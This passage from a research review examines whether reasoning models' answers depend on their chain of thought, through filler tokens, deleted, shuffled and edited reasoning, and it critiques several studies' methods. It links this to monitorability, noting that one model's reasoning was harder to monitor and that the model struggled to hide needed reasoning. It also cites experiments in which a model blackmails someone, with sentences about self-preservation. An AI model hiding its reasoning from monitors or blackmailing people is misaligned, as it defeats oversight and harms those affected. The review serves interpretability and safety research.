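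*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a smaller test with 24 newly written prompts, most of which require combining several facts. In one, the model must count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the chemical element with that atomic number. Without reasoning tokens, Astra answered this prompt correctly every time, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the prompt described Belgrade as the national capital furthest downstream on the Danube, and to 20% when the model also had to identify the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace.

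Astra's accuracy fell as the questions required more steps, as it would if the model were working through them internally. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But even with zero reasoning tokens, Astra may be doing more than one ordinary pass through its layers. Forkast also reports that the model repeats its layers, which would let it do more sequential work per token.

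A model depends less on its chain of thought for any fixed set of problems as it gets better at solving them without reasoning, even if reinforcement learning has also taught it to use long chains well. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and partly attributes this to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

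Even meaningless tokens raised some of Astra's scores. When the researchers who made the time-horizon estimate added a row of counting numbers to the prompt, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 2.1 percentage points with 10 numbers, 6.5 with 50 and 12.4 with 500. Part of Astra's effort curve could therefore come from extra computation, regardless of the reasoning's content. The effect varied by task, and on one numerical test of strategic behaviour, 10 numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points. To attribute a rise in accuracy to the content of Astra's reasoning, a researcher would need to compare the reasoning with the same number of filler tokens.

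## Deleting, shuffling or replacing the finished reasoning

Researchers test which parts of a chain of thought an answer depends on by letting a model finish its reasoning, altering part of the text and asking for the answer again. Two teams concluded from such tests that reinforcement learning makes answers depend more on the reasoning, but their data support this less well than their summaries suggest.

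### Four causal patterns

Fu and colleagues compared five ordinary models with five reasoning models on six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and logic. They treated the instruction, the thinking, the visible solution and the answer as variables, though ordinary models have no separate thinking. They altered one variable at a time, held the others fixed and checked whether accuracy fell.

Fu and colleagues replaced parts of the thinking and the solution with random content. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which they were extending, had replaced digits at random in mathematics and negated the last third of the statements in logic. Fu and colleagues also added a misleading hint to the instruction, "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer.

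They counted an effect only if it passed McNemar's test at the 1% level. This test ignores problems whose result stays the same. It asks whether the answers that went from right to wrong outnumber those that went from wrong to right by more than chance would explain. The results sort each pairing of a model with a task into one of four patterns:

| Pattern | Does changing the chain matter? | Does the hint matter? | Ordinary models (30 pairs) | Reasoning models (30 pairs) |
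|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (the ideal) | Yes | No | 9 | 19 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 7 | 9 |
| Isolation | No | No | 8 | 1 |

For reasoning models, the chain counts as mattering if either the thinking or the solution has a significant effect. The ideal pattern appeared in 30% of pairs for ordinary models and 63% for reasoning models. The rate was 83% for both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but only 50% for each of the three distilled models. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

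The ideal pattern combines two properties, though, and they come apart in the results. Three of the models started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Chain mattered | Hint mattered | Ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 6 of 6 tasks | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

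QwQ-32B has the ideal pattern more often because the hint never affected it, although changing its chain mattered slightly less often. The other reasoning models show something similar. The chain mattered about as often for R1 and QwQ (11 of 12 pairs) as for the distilled models (17 of 18), but the hint mattered less often (1 of 12 compared with 9 of 18). The study is therefore decent evidence that R1 and QwQ were harder to mislead, but not that their answers depended on the chain more often than those of the distilled models or Qwen's chat model. The ordinary models whose chains often didn't matter were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

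Small differences can also move a pair from one pattern to another. R1 missed the ideal pattern on addition because it got 9 fewer problems out of 500 right with the hint. On FOLIO, a logic benchmark, GPT-4 got 10 fewer problems out of 204 right when its chain was randomised, but that drop wasn't significant. The researchers' GRPO runs, which compare one model before and after training, are a more direct test of reinforcement learning.

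### Why randomising the thinking did so little

Randomising R1's long thinking had no significant effect on any task. Randomising its much shorter visible solution had a significant effect on all six, including the multiplication task already described. The table gives R1's accuracy on the other five:

| Task | Unchanged | Thinking randomised | Solution randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit addition | 99.6% | 99.4% | 27.8% |
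| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 89.3% | 88.7% | 79.3% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 79.9% | 78.4% | 63.7% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 80.7% | 80.6% | 74.0% |

Intervening on the thinking reduced accuracy by at most 1.9% of its original value, while intervening on the solution reduced it by 8.3% to 72.1%. The test can't show that R1's thinking is useless, even though the first loss was small.

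The thinking can influence the answer by two routes. The model can read the thinking directly when it writes the answer, or the thinking can shape the solution, which then shapes the answer and is therefore called a mediator. Fu and colleagues blocked the second route by keeping the original solution in place when they randomised the thinking.

Let t be the original thinking, t′ the randomised thinking, and x(t) the solution that the model writes after thinking t. Then

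direct effect = P(correct | t, x(t)) − P(correct | t′, x(t))

total effect = P(correct | t, x(t)) − P(correct | t′, x(t′))

The experiment measured the direct effect. For the total effect, the model would have to write a new solution after reading the randomised thinking.

The thinking could be essential and still have a direct effect of zero, if it affects the answer only through the written solution. Suppose R1 works out 84, 36 and 9 in its thinking about the bakery, then writes a solution with the same numbers. If a researcher changes the 84 in the thinking to 88, the solution still leads to 9, so the model answers 9. If the researcher also deletes the solution and has the model write another, the model may use the 88 and answer 10.

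Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring the total effect. In their experiment, R1 scored only about 5 points lower on MATH-500 without its thinking. But R1 could redo the work in its reply, and missing thinking may lower accuracy less than thinking full of errors.

The figures for the solution are also direct effects. R1 could still read its intact thinking when the solution was randomised, which may be why it solved 85.8% of MATH-500. On multiplication, GPT-4 lost 95.3% of its accuracy when its chain was randomised, while R1 lost 34.1% when its solution was randomised. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4 depends more on written reasoning, because GPT-4 has no separate thinking to use when its chain is randomised.

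R1's result also doesn't hold for every model trained by reinforcement learning. For QwQ-32B, randomising the thinking had a significant effect on four of the six tasks, even with the solution held fixed.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A prompt can also change how much an answer depends on the chain, without any training. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with different numbers of worked examples and averaged the relative effects over six tasks:

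| Examples in the prompt | Effect of randomising the chain | Effect of the hint | Tasks with the ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 16.2% | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 9.2% | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 47.3% | 5.7% | 2 of 6 |
| 8 | 47.3% | 10.0% | 3 of 6 |

The increase came from the first two examples, and adding more did not raise the effect further. Almost all of the increase was on two logic benchmarks, where the effect of randomising the chain rose from 17.9% to 45.6% (ProofWriter) and from 15.8% to 46.6% (FOLIO). The effect could hardly rise on multiplication or grade-school mathematics, where it was already close to 100%.

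GPT-3.5 seems to have ignored its chain of thought when doing addition. Bao and colleagues found that random digits in the chain lowered its accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%. A fully correct chain didn't help, and even with a correct chain, a misleading hint cut accuracy from 76.8% to 19.8%. But on grade-school word problems, the same model lost nearly all its accuracy when the digits in its chain changed. How much prompted models depend on their written reasoning varies widely by task and prompt, so any single figure for them is a poor baseline.

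### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, make a much stronger claim for reinforcement learning. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time, and by supplying each sentence alone. Necessity, N, is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency, S, is the share that yield the original answer on their own. They combine the two in a single score:

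score = N × (1 − S)

If two of six sentences are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28. A score near 1 would mean that every sentence is necessary and none is sufficient alone. The table shows five of the models on two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Model | Classified as | SST-2: N / S | GSM8K: N / S |
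|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |
| "DeepSeek-R1-32B" | Reinforcement learning | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | Thinking without reinforcement learning | 1.4% / 96.8% | 15.7% / 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 0.3% / 98.9% | 10.9% / 88.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning, rather than thinking itself, makes the written steps matter. But the second column of the table is unreliable. According to their methods section, the "R1" models with 32 and 70 billion parameters are the distilled models R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so they don't belong in the reinforcement learning group.

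They also acknowledge that xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and that they classified it by its behaviour. This makes the argument circular, because they classified Grok-4 as lacking reinforcement learning based on its low necessity, then counted it as evidence that such models have low necessity. Their general-purpose group also includes gpt-oss-120b, even though its smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, is one of the clearest cases of direct reinforcement learning.

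Without the distilled models, the claim rests on o4-mini, whose actual chain of thought OpenAI hides. Basu and Chakraborty instead deleted sentences from its visible reply to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Each time they asked for a new answer, o4-mini could generate new hidden reasoning first.

The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. SST-2 has only two answers, so a model that guessed at random would match its original answer about half the time. A sufficiency of 1.6% means that o4-mini almost never matched it, although every prompt still contained the full review. Shuffling the sentences of its reasoning, which removes nothing, changed 91% of its answers. The program that extracted the answers probably often failed to find one and counted that as a change. This is far more likely than the model reversing its judgement of nearly every review.

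Such failures did occur elsewhere in the study. An early version of the program misread Claude Opus's answers on AG News, which involves sorting news by topic. It calculated 27% accuracy and 73% necessity, so the model appeared to depend heavily on its reasoning. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program, the figures were 86% and 3.5%.

Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on SST-2 when the prompt asked for a one-word answer, which Basu and Chakraborty take as proof that it can't do the task without reasoning. But random guessing would get about half the reviews right, so the scoring program probably failed to find the model's answers here too. The study is therefore very weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

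### Redundancy and single-step tests

A low necessity score can mislead too. Suppose a model solves the bakery problem in two ways. It first subtracts the 48 rolls from 84 and divides the remaining 36 by 4. As a check, it works out that 84 rolls would fill 21 bags and 48 would fill 12, which leaves 9. If a researcher deletes any one sentence, the other calculation still gives the answer. Every sentence then gets a necessity score of zero, even if the model would fail without the chain.

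Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this objection. They argue that if a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1%, they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd. But if necessity N is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/N, so their formula gives at most 1,000 routes. As the bakery example shows, two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, and GPT-5.4 already has one in the review in its prompt.

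Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a score that allows for redundancy. They test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them. To make an error, they add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers in a step. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it when testing it. They then force an answer right after the step and record the probability of the model's original final answer, y*. If C is the intact context, s the step, and C′ and s′ their altered versions, the True Thinking Score is

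TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

The first difference measures whether the step is necessary when the other steps are intact, and the second measures whether it can lead to the answer when they are damaged. If a checking step raises the probability from 0.93 to 0.95 in an intact chain, but from 0.10 to 0.70 in a damaged one, the score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31. Testing necessity alone would give 0.02 and miss most of the step's influence.

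Even with this allowance, most steps scored low. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. About 12% of the steps in which this model checked its own work scored below 0.005. The researchers found similar distributions on easier mathematics and commonsense questions. They call the low-scoring steps "decorative".

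These results are hard to reconcile with the 91% necessity that Basu and Chakraborty report for a larger model in the same distilled family. The two studies used different problems, but Zhao and colleagues measured probabilities directly, so they didn't have to extract an answer from a reply.

"Decorative" may still be too strong, because the score misses two kinds of influence. The first is influence through later steps. Forcing an answer right after "Seven trays of 12 make 84 rolls" may give 9 a low probability whether the sentence contains 84 or 88, although the rest of the solution depends on that number. This is the mediation problem again, and it fits the finding that later steps score higher on average. The second is influence through redundant calculations that take several steps. Damaging the context also damages all the earlier steps of the second calculation, so the one intact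 step may not be enough to reach the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal path.

Deleting steps cumulatively gives a better idea of how much of its reasoning a model needs. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, did this with five reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks. They used only problems that a model solved with its chain but failed in at least four of five attempts without it. They removed any step that gave away the answer by itself, and kept only as much of the chain, from the start, as the model needed to answer correctly. They then deleted steps one at a time, restoring a step if the model got fewer than four of five answers right without it or if the remaining text became too improbable to the model.

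When no further step could be removed, between 18% and 31% of the steps in that opening remained. The models depended on the chain from the start, because they failed without it, but most individual steps could be removed. The researchers note that intervening on a single step often has no measurable effect. A step may become necessary only after the steps that could substitute for it are removed.

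Deleting steps in random order left only slightly more of them, between 22% and 33%. A chain may therefore contain several different small sets of steps that would each be enough. Reinforcement learning made no clear difference in this test. gpt-oss-20b needed 23% of the steps on one benchmark and 31% on the other, and the distilled R1 models needed 22% to 28%.

Deleting a single step is also an unfair way to compare prompted and reasoning models, because reasoning models write longer chains, which have more room for redundant calculations and checks.

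### Shuffled reasoning

Shuffling keeps the content of a reasoning chain but scrambles its order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines, words or tokens of finished chains from three models, then forced an answer. The table shows accuracy on the 2025 AIME.

| Change to the chain | OLMo-3.1-32B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
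| None | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Chain removed | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The models depended almost completely on the chain's content and hardly at all on the order of its lines. Shuffling words destroys their order almost as thoroughly as shuffling tokens does, yet two of the three models lost almost nothing. Broken words are therefore a more likely cause of the damage from shuffling tokens than the one He and colleagues propose, which is that restoring the order is serial work.

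Part of the explanation is that the chains state the answer. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the answer, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered accuracy only to 71.3%, so the order mattered little even when the model couldn't copy the answer. The model may still have needed only one easy step to work out the answer. In one example, the answer is 70 and the chain contains "21+49". Masking all the digits reduced accuracy to zero.

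These experiments test how well a model can extract an answer from finished reasoning, which is a different skill from producing the reasoning. A model might need to write its steps in order, because each builds on the last, but still be able to read them in any order afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned OLMo with its base version, which had only been pretrained. With the lines shuffled, the base model scored 78.7% and the tuned model 78.0%. The base model was almost certainly given chains written by the tuned model, since a model with only pretraining would be unlikely to solve that many AIME problems itself. If so, pretraining alone is enough to make a forced answer follow a supplied chain, and strong dependence in such a test needn't come from reinforcement learning.

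The two versions differed more on competitive programming problems. Shuffling the lines lowered the base model's score from 53.2% to 37.9% and the tuned model's from 55.9% to 46.3%. The other two models lost about 2 and 7 points on the same problems, so the paper's summary that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point doesn't hold for code. A model that copies code from a shuffled chain has to put the lines back in order itself.

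## Editing a thought and letting the model continue

A model that continues reasoning after an edit can follow the changed thought, correct it, or ignore it. Lanham and colleagues let models continue after the edit in their added-mistakes test of short prompted chains. Researchers have since made similar edits to the long chains of reasoning models. Some report near-perfect recovery, and others report that the models are easily misled. Most of the disagreement comes from where the researchers put the new text and how much they added.

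### Seven edits to a model's own chain

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Five were distilled R1 models, and the others included QwQ-32B and LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B. They used only problems that every model had solved: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic.

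They cut each model's own correct chain at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, made one of seven edits at the cut, and had the same model finish the chain eight times. This produced about 2.9 million continuations. The table shows how often four of the models still reached the right answer in mathematics after the earliest edits.

| Edit at 10% of the chain | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | EXAONE-Deep-32B |
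|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 85.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Whole opening paraphrased | 79.1% | 83.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Last step garbled with random characters | 80.2% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Last step replaced by a Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0% | 94.4% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| Wrong step added | 81.6% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| False mathematical fact added | 82.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
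| Last step replaced by the start of an unrelated chain | 82.5% | 94.1% | 96.6% | 48.7% |

Planted errors did almost no harm to the three larger models. The smallest model's scores exaggerate the harm, because it reached the right answer only 85.1% of the time even after a correct step. A weak model that solves a problem once won't solve it every time. The experiment never had models resume an unedited chain, so the correct step is the closest thing to a control. The smallest model's accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower after the wrong step than after the correct one.

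Larger models generally recovered more often, and later edits usually did less damage. For the smallest model, accuracy after a wrong step rose from 81.6% when the edit came at 10% of the chain to 93.3% when it came at 90%. QwQ-32B was an exception, since a Wikipedia paragraph lowered its accuracy to 84.7% near the start of the chain and to 76.5% near the end.

The models differed more clearly when errors were repeated. On the logic problems, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, with one paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 94.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has the same base model, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the smallest model.

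In another test, one model finished a chain that a different model had begun. The researchers counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations were right. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the problems begun by the smallest model, but the smallest model recovered only 67% of those begun by QwQ-32B, about the same as with its own chains (65%). Recovery therefore depends mainly on how capable the model that finishes the chain is, because a capable model can solve the problem again from the question, whatever the chain contains.

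### Why a right answer is ambiguous

One problem is to find a two-digit number N that becomes 12 less than 9N when a 5 is written in front of it. This means 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. Von Recum and colleagues inserted into a reasoning chain on this problem the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that this was not quite right, went back to the wording of the problem and restated the correct relation.

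A second model that ignored the false claim would also answer 64. As with the bakery problem, the recovery rate counts both as successes, although only the first model used the inserted text.

The false claim was also easy to reject. It makes 9N smaller than 500 + N, but in the problem 9N is larger. A model that used the claim instead of the problem's relation would get N = 61.25, which isn't a two-digit whole number. An error that fits the problem and leads to a plausible answer would be a harder test.

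### Doubt and the cost of recovery

The text a model writes after an edit is more informative than its answer. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences did so. The rate jumped immediately after most edits, rose least after harmless ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

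This is good evidence that the models responded to the inserted text, and it rules out the simplest explanation of the high recovery rates, that models ignore their chains of thought. It doesn't show that expressing doubt caused the recovery. Continuations that reached the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't.

To test the effect of doubt, the researchers added "Wait" after the edits on the logic problems. For edits at 10% of the chain, this raised the average recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit had inserted the start of an unrelated chain, but by only about 1 point when it had inserted a wrong step or a false fact. Most models already recovered from these errors, so there was little room for improvement. The test therefore shows that a prompt to reconsider helps a model that has been led off topic, but much less about how models repair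 errors.

Recovery also takes extra reasoning. Inserting a wrong step made the chains of eight models 9% to 32% longer on average, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made them 53% to 665% longer, not counting the inserted text. In the ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, even a correct step made the chains about five times as long. Restarting that model partway through a chain may have disrupted it regardless of what the inserted text contained.

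QwQ-32B almost always reached the right answer after a wrong step, but it wrote 16% more to do so. An experiment that recorded only answers would miss this extra text.

### The harm done by paraphrase

Paraphrasing harmed most of the distilled models more than planted errors did, even though it left the mathematics unchanged. An ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reworded the whole chain up to the point where the model being tested continued it. When that point came after only the first 10% of the chain, the four distilled R1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters reached the right answer in 78% to 86% of continuations. When the chat model instead added a correct step, they did so in 93% to 99%.

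Von Recum and colleagues attribute the harm to a loss of doubt. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they added. The reasoning chains of these four models also became 35% to 62% shorter on average.

The loss of doubt can't be the whole explanation, though. Paraphrasing shortened QwQ-32B's chains by 44%, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed at about 99%. Adding "Wait" after a paraphrase raised recovery on the logic problems by at most 3 points. Some paraphrases may also have lost information, since GPT-5.1 judged only 93% of a sample in mathematics to be equivalent to the original. But the other 7% are too few to explain a loss of 16 points, and QwQ-32B's accuracy held even though its chains were paraphrased in the same way.

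A distilled model has learned to imitate a particular style of reasoning, so it may do worse when continuing text written in another style. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers reached through its own varied attempts, which might make it less sensitive to wording. This would explain the contrast between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, but the two models also learned from different data, and two models are too few to confirm the explanation.

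### Thoughts that models follow

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much poorer recovery. They placed a foreign thought at the very start of a model's thinking and let the model continue from there. The thought was one of four types:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- a chain that solves an unrelated question
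- a chain that solves a slightly altered version of the question
- a chain that solves the right question incorrectly

The main tests used distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding problems. Every type of thought lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

The same models could usually identify these thoughts as unhelpful when asked about them directly, unless the thoughts were incorrect solutions. Large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, yet followed them when the thoughts appeared in their own thinking. The direct question gave them a reason to check whether the thought addressed the problem, which they lacked when the thought was part of the chain.

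Larger models were also more easily distracted by short irrelevant thoughts. When the researchers injected only the first 10% of an unrelated chain, the smallest distilled R1 model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Larger models had no advantage in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The pattern was weaker with longer extracts, which distracted models of every size.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model with short irrelevant thoughts inserted. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the wrong topic. It stopped to reconsider in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked a step within the wrong problem and never detected that the problem itself was wrong. Counting words such as "wait" would therefore overstate how often models detect an edit.

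In 16 of the successes, the model detected that it had been working on something else. In another 9, it solved the problem in its visible reply, and in 5 it got the right answer by chance. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the injected thought raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 when that thought was an incorrect solution or a full-length solution to an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half their original accuracy with these two types of thought.

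### Why the two studies disagree

| | Von Recum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking before the new text | The model's own correct reasoning | None |
| New text | Usually one step | Between a tenth of a chain and a whole chain |
| Problems | Only those that every model had solved | All, except in the test of incorrect solutions |

Even an edit 10% of the way through the chain leaves a model with some of its own reasoning, normally including a restatement of the problem, so it can return to that reasoning after the edit. The models in the second study had only the question in the prompt and reasoning about something else. When that reasoning was a complete chain ending in a final answer, the natural continuation was to stop.

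The choice of problems probably matters less. Recovery rates are high on solved problems partly because those problems are within the models' ability, but Yang and colleagues compared each score with the model's ordinary accuracy on the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the fall.

The results agree better where the edits are similar. Of the seven edits, the start of an unrelated chain is the closest to an irrelevant thought. When it came 10% of the way through the chain, it made EXAONE-Deep-32B fail in more than half of its mathematics continuations. When it came at 90%, the model reached the right answer 80% of the time. Having more of its own reasoning to return to seems to have helped. The distilled R1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters still succeeded 90% to 95% of the time after the early edit, perhaps because the new text was only one sentence long.

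The recoverability test in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) separates some of these factors. It takes problems the model has already solved, keeps the opening of the model's own reasoning, and then inserts reasoning the same model wrote for another question. Researchers can vary the lengths of the opening and the distraction independently to see which determines whether the model recovers.

### On-policy and off-policy edits

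All of these edits are off-policy, meaning that the new text is not what the model would have written at that point. In the bakery problem, "Seven trays of 12 make 88 rolls" is off-policy for a model that never makes this mistake. To make an on-policy edit, the researcher has the model rewrite the sentence until it produces one with a different meaning, such as "The 48 rolls sold would have filled 12 bags", if the model sometimes starts that way. Bogdan and colleagues made on-policy comparisons by letting chains continue from a resampled sentence.

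*Thought Branches* (2025) compares off-policy and resampled edits in scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or written by the same model in another context. They had little effect on how often the model blackmailed or reported. They often looked out of place, and models either didn't use them or soon overrode them. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour.

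An off-policy edit with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the original thought didn't matter, because the model may have rejected the replacement for not fitting. The high recovery rates in the seven-edit experiment have this weakness, since a different model wrote the wrong steps and false facts. But in *Thought Branches*, on-policy edits to sentences about self-preservation also changed little, which suggests that those sentences had little influence.

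On-policy edits are also limited, because they can test only alternatives that the model sometimes produces. They can't show what happens after an error it never makes. Off-policy text can also strongly influence the model, as the injected thoughts did when they were long and had none of the model's own reasoning before them.

Models can override corrections as well as errors. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning chains that contained false claims about internet protocols. Editing the chains to steer them away from these claims reversed the wrong outcome in only 22.5% of cases. Some of the questions also contained false statements, so a model could pick up an error again from the prompt.

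Repairing a planted error and undoing a correction may be the same behaviour. In both cases, the model returns to the conclusion it would have reached without the edit. If so, a high recovery rate on solved problems comes partly from choosing problems where that conclusion was right.

### Scoring whether the model responds coherently

One way to avoid the ambiguity of a right answer is to insert a step that should make the model either change its answer or object. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, using multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond and the factual part of MMLU. The inserted steps restated the answer options, either moving each option to the next letter or adding a mistake to the option the model had chosen.

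Suppose option A in the bakery problem is 9 bags, but the planted step lists 9 bags as option B. A coherent model can either point out the mistake and answer A, or use the new letters and answer B. A model fails the test if it answers A without mentioning the change, though that answer would count as a success in an ordinary recovery rate.

The researchers inserted these steps near the beginning, middle and end of the thinking. In a second test, they changed the conclusion of the finished thinking and checked whether the model's answer matched the new conclusion. They either stated a different answer abruptly or had GPT-4o-mini write a plausible argument for it. The table shows results for four of the six models they tested.

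| Model | Coherent response to a planted step: GPQA / MMLU | Answer matches a planted conclusion: GPQA / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.5% / 57.2% | 39.7% / 78.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.8% / 68.0% | 40.8% / 81.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | 55.9% / 68.2% | 29.9% / 49.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% / 65.6% | 19.5% / 13.4% |

The third model is the second model with extra training by outcome-based reinforcement learning. This training hardly changed how coherently the model responded to planted steps, but it made the model much less likely to accept a planted conclusion.

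The form of the planted step mattered more than the extra training. When Xiong and colleagues moved the options to new letters, QwQ-32B responded coherently 40% of the time if the step read like ordinary forward reasoning and 69% if it read like a decision to go back and check. They suggest that backtracking leads a model to look at the new text again, whereas it may pass over an ordinary step.

They interpret the low agreement with planted conclusions as a sign that reinforcement learning makes the answer less dependent on the thinking. But the edit changed only the conclusion, and all the reasoning before it still supported the original answer. It is at least as likely that a model that keeps that answer is relying on most of its thinking and rejecting one unsupported sentence.

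QwQ-32B's results on GPQA fit this second explanation. When it had to answer immediately after an abrupt false conclusion, it accepted that conclusion only 12% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the same model got only 40% of GPQA questions right without a chain of thought, so it probably took most of these answers from the rest of the thinking rather than recalling them. It could have recalled the answers to the factual MMLU questions, so those results fit either explanation.

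The study also compared immediate answers with answers given after a visible explanation. On GPQA, the two differed in 29% to 51% of cases for five of the models and in 16% for QwQ-32B. The visible reply evidently does more than summarise the thinking. An edit to the thinking can therefore lose or gain an effect during the reply, and this problem also complicated Fu and colleagues' test with randomised thinking.

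### The RFEval benchmark

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) applied a stricter definition to 12 open reasoning models. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and research paper review. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of each tested model's thinking, let the model continue, and compared the result with its ordinary response.

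The definition uses the idea of a stance, which is the answer that a piece of text supports. A response has stance consistency if each part (the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer) either keeps the stance of the text before it or identifies a specific flaw that justifies the change. The planted argument has causal influence if the stance of the model's reasoning or its final answer differs from the ordinary response. A model counts as faithful on a problem only if

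- its ordinary response is consistent,
- its response to the planted argument is consistent, and
- the planted argument had causal influence.

The benchmark scores only cases where the planted argument opposes the model's original stance, because otherwise an unchanged answer would reveal nothing.

Across all models, 50.3% of cases met the definition. Qwen3-32B had the highest score, at 73.3%, while gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5%. Scores were lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). In two model families, scores fell when developers added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

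Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument. Many models made silent corrections, giving an answer that departed from the flawed argument without identifying the flaw anywhere in the response. The inconsistency often appeared as soon as gpt-oss models began their own reasoning, while in Qwen and distilled R1 models it more often appeared later, between the reasoning and the explanation or the answer.

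The overall score is hard to interpret because the benchmark requires causal influence. If a model reads the flawed argument, explains the flaw and returns to its original answer, it fails because neither the stance of its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Xiong and colleagues would count the same response as a success. A low score may therefore mean that the model corrects flaws silently, which makes its reasoning harder to trust, or that it corrects them openly, as most users would want.

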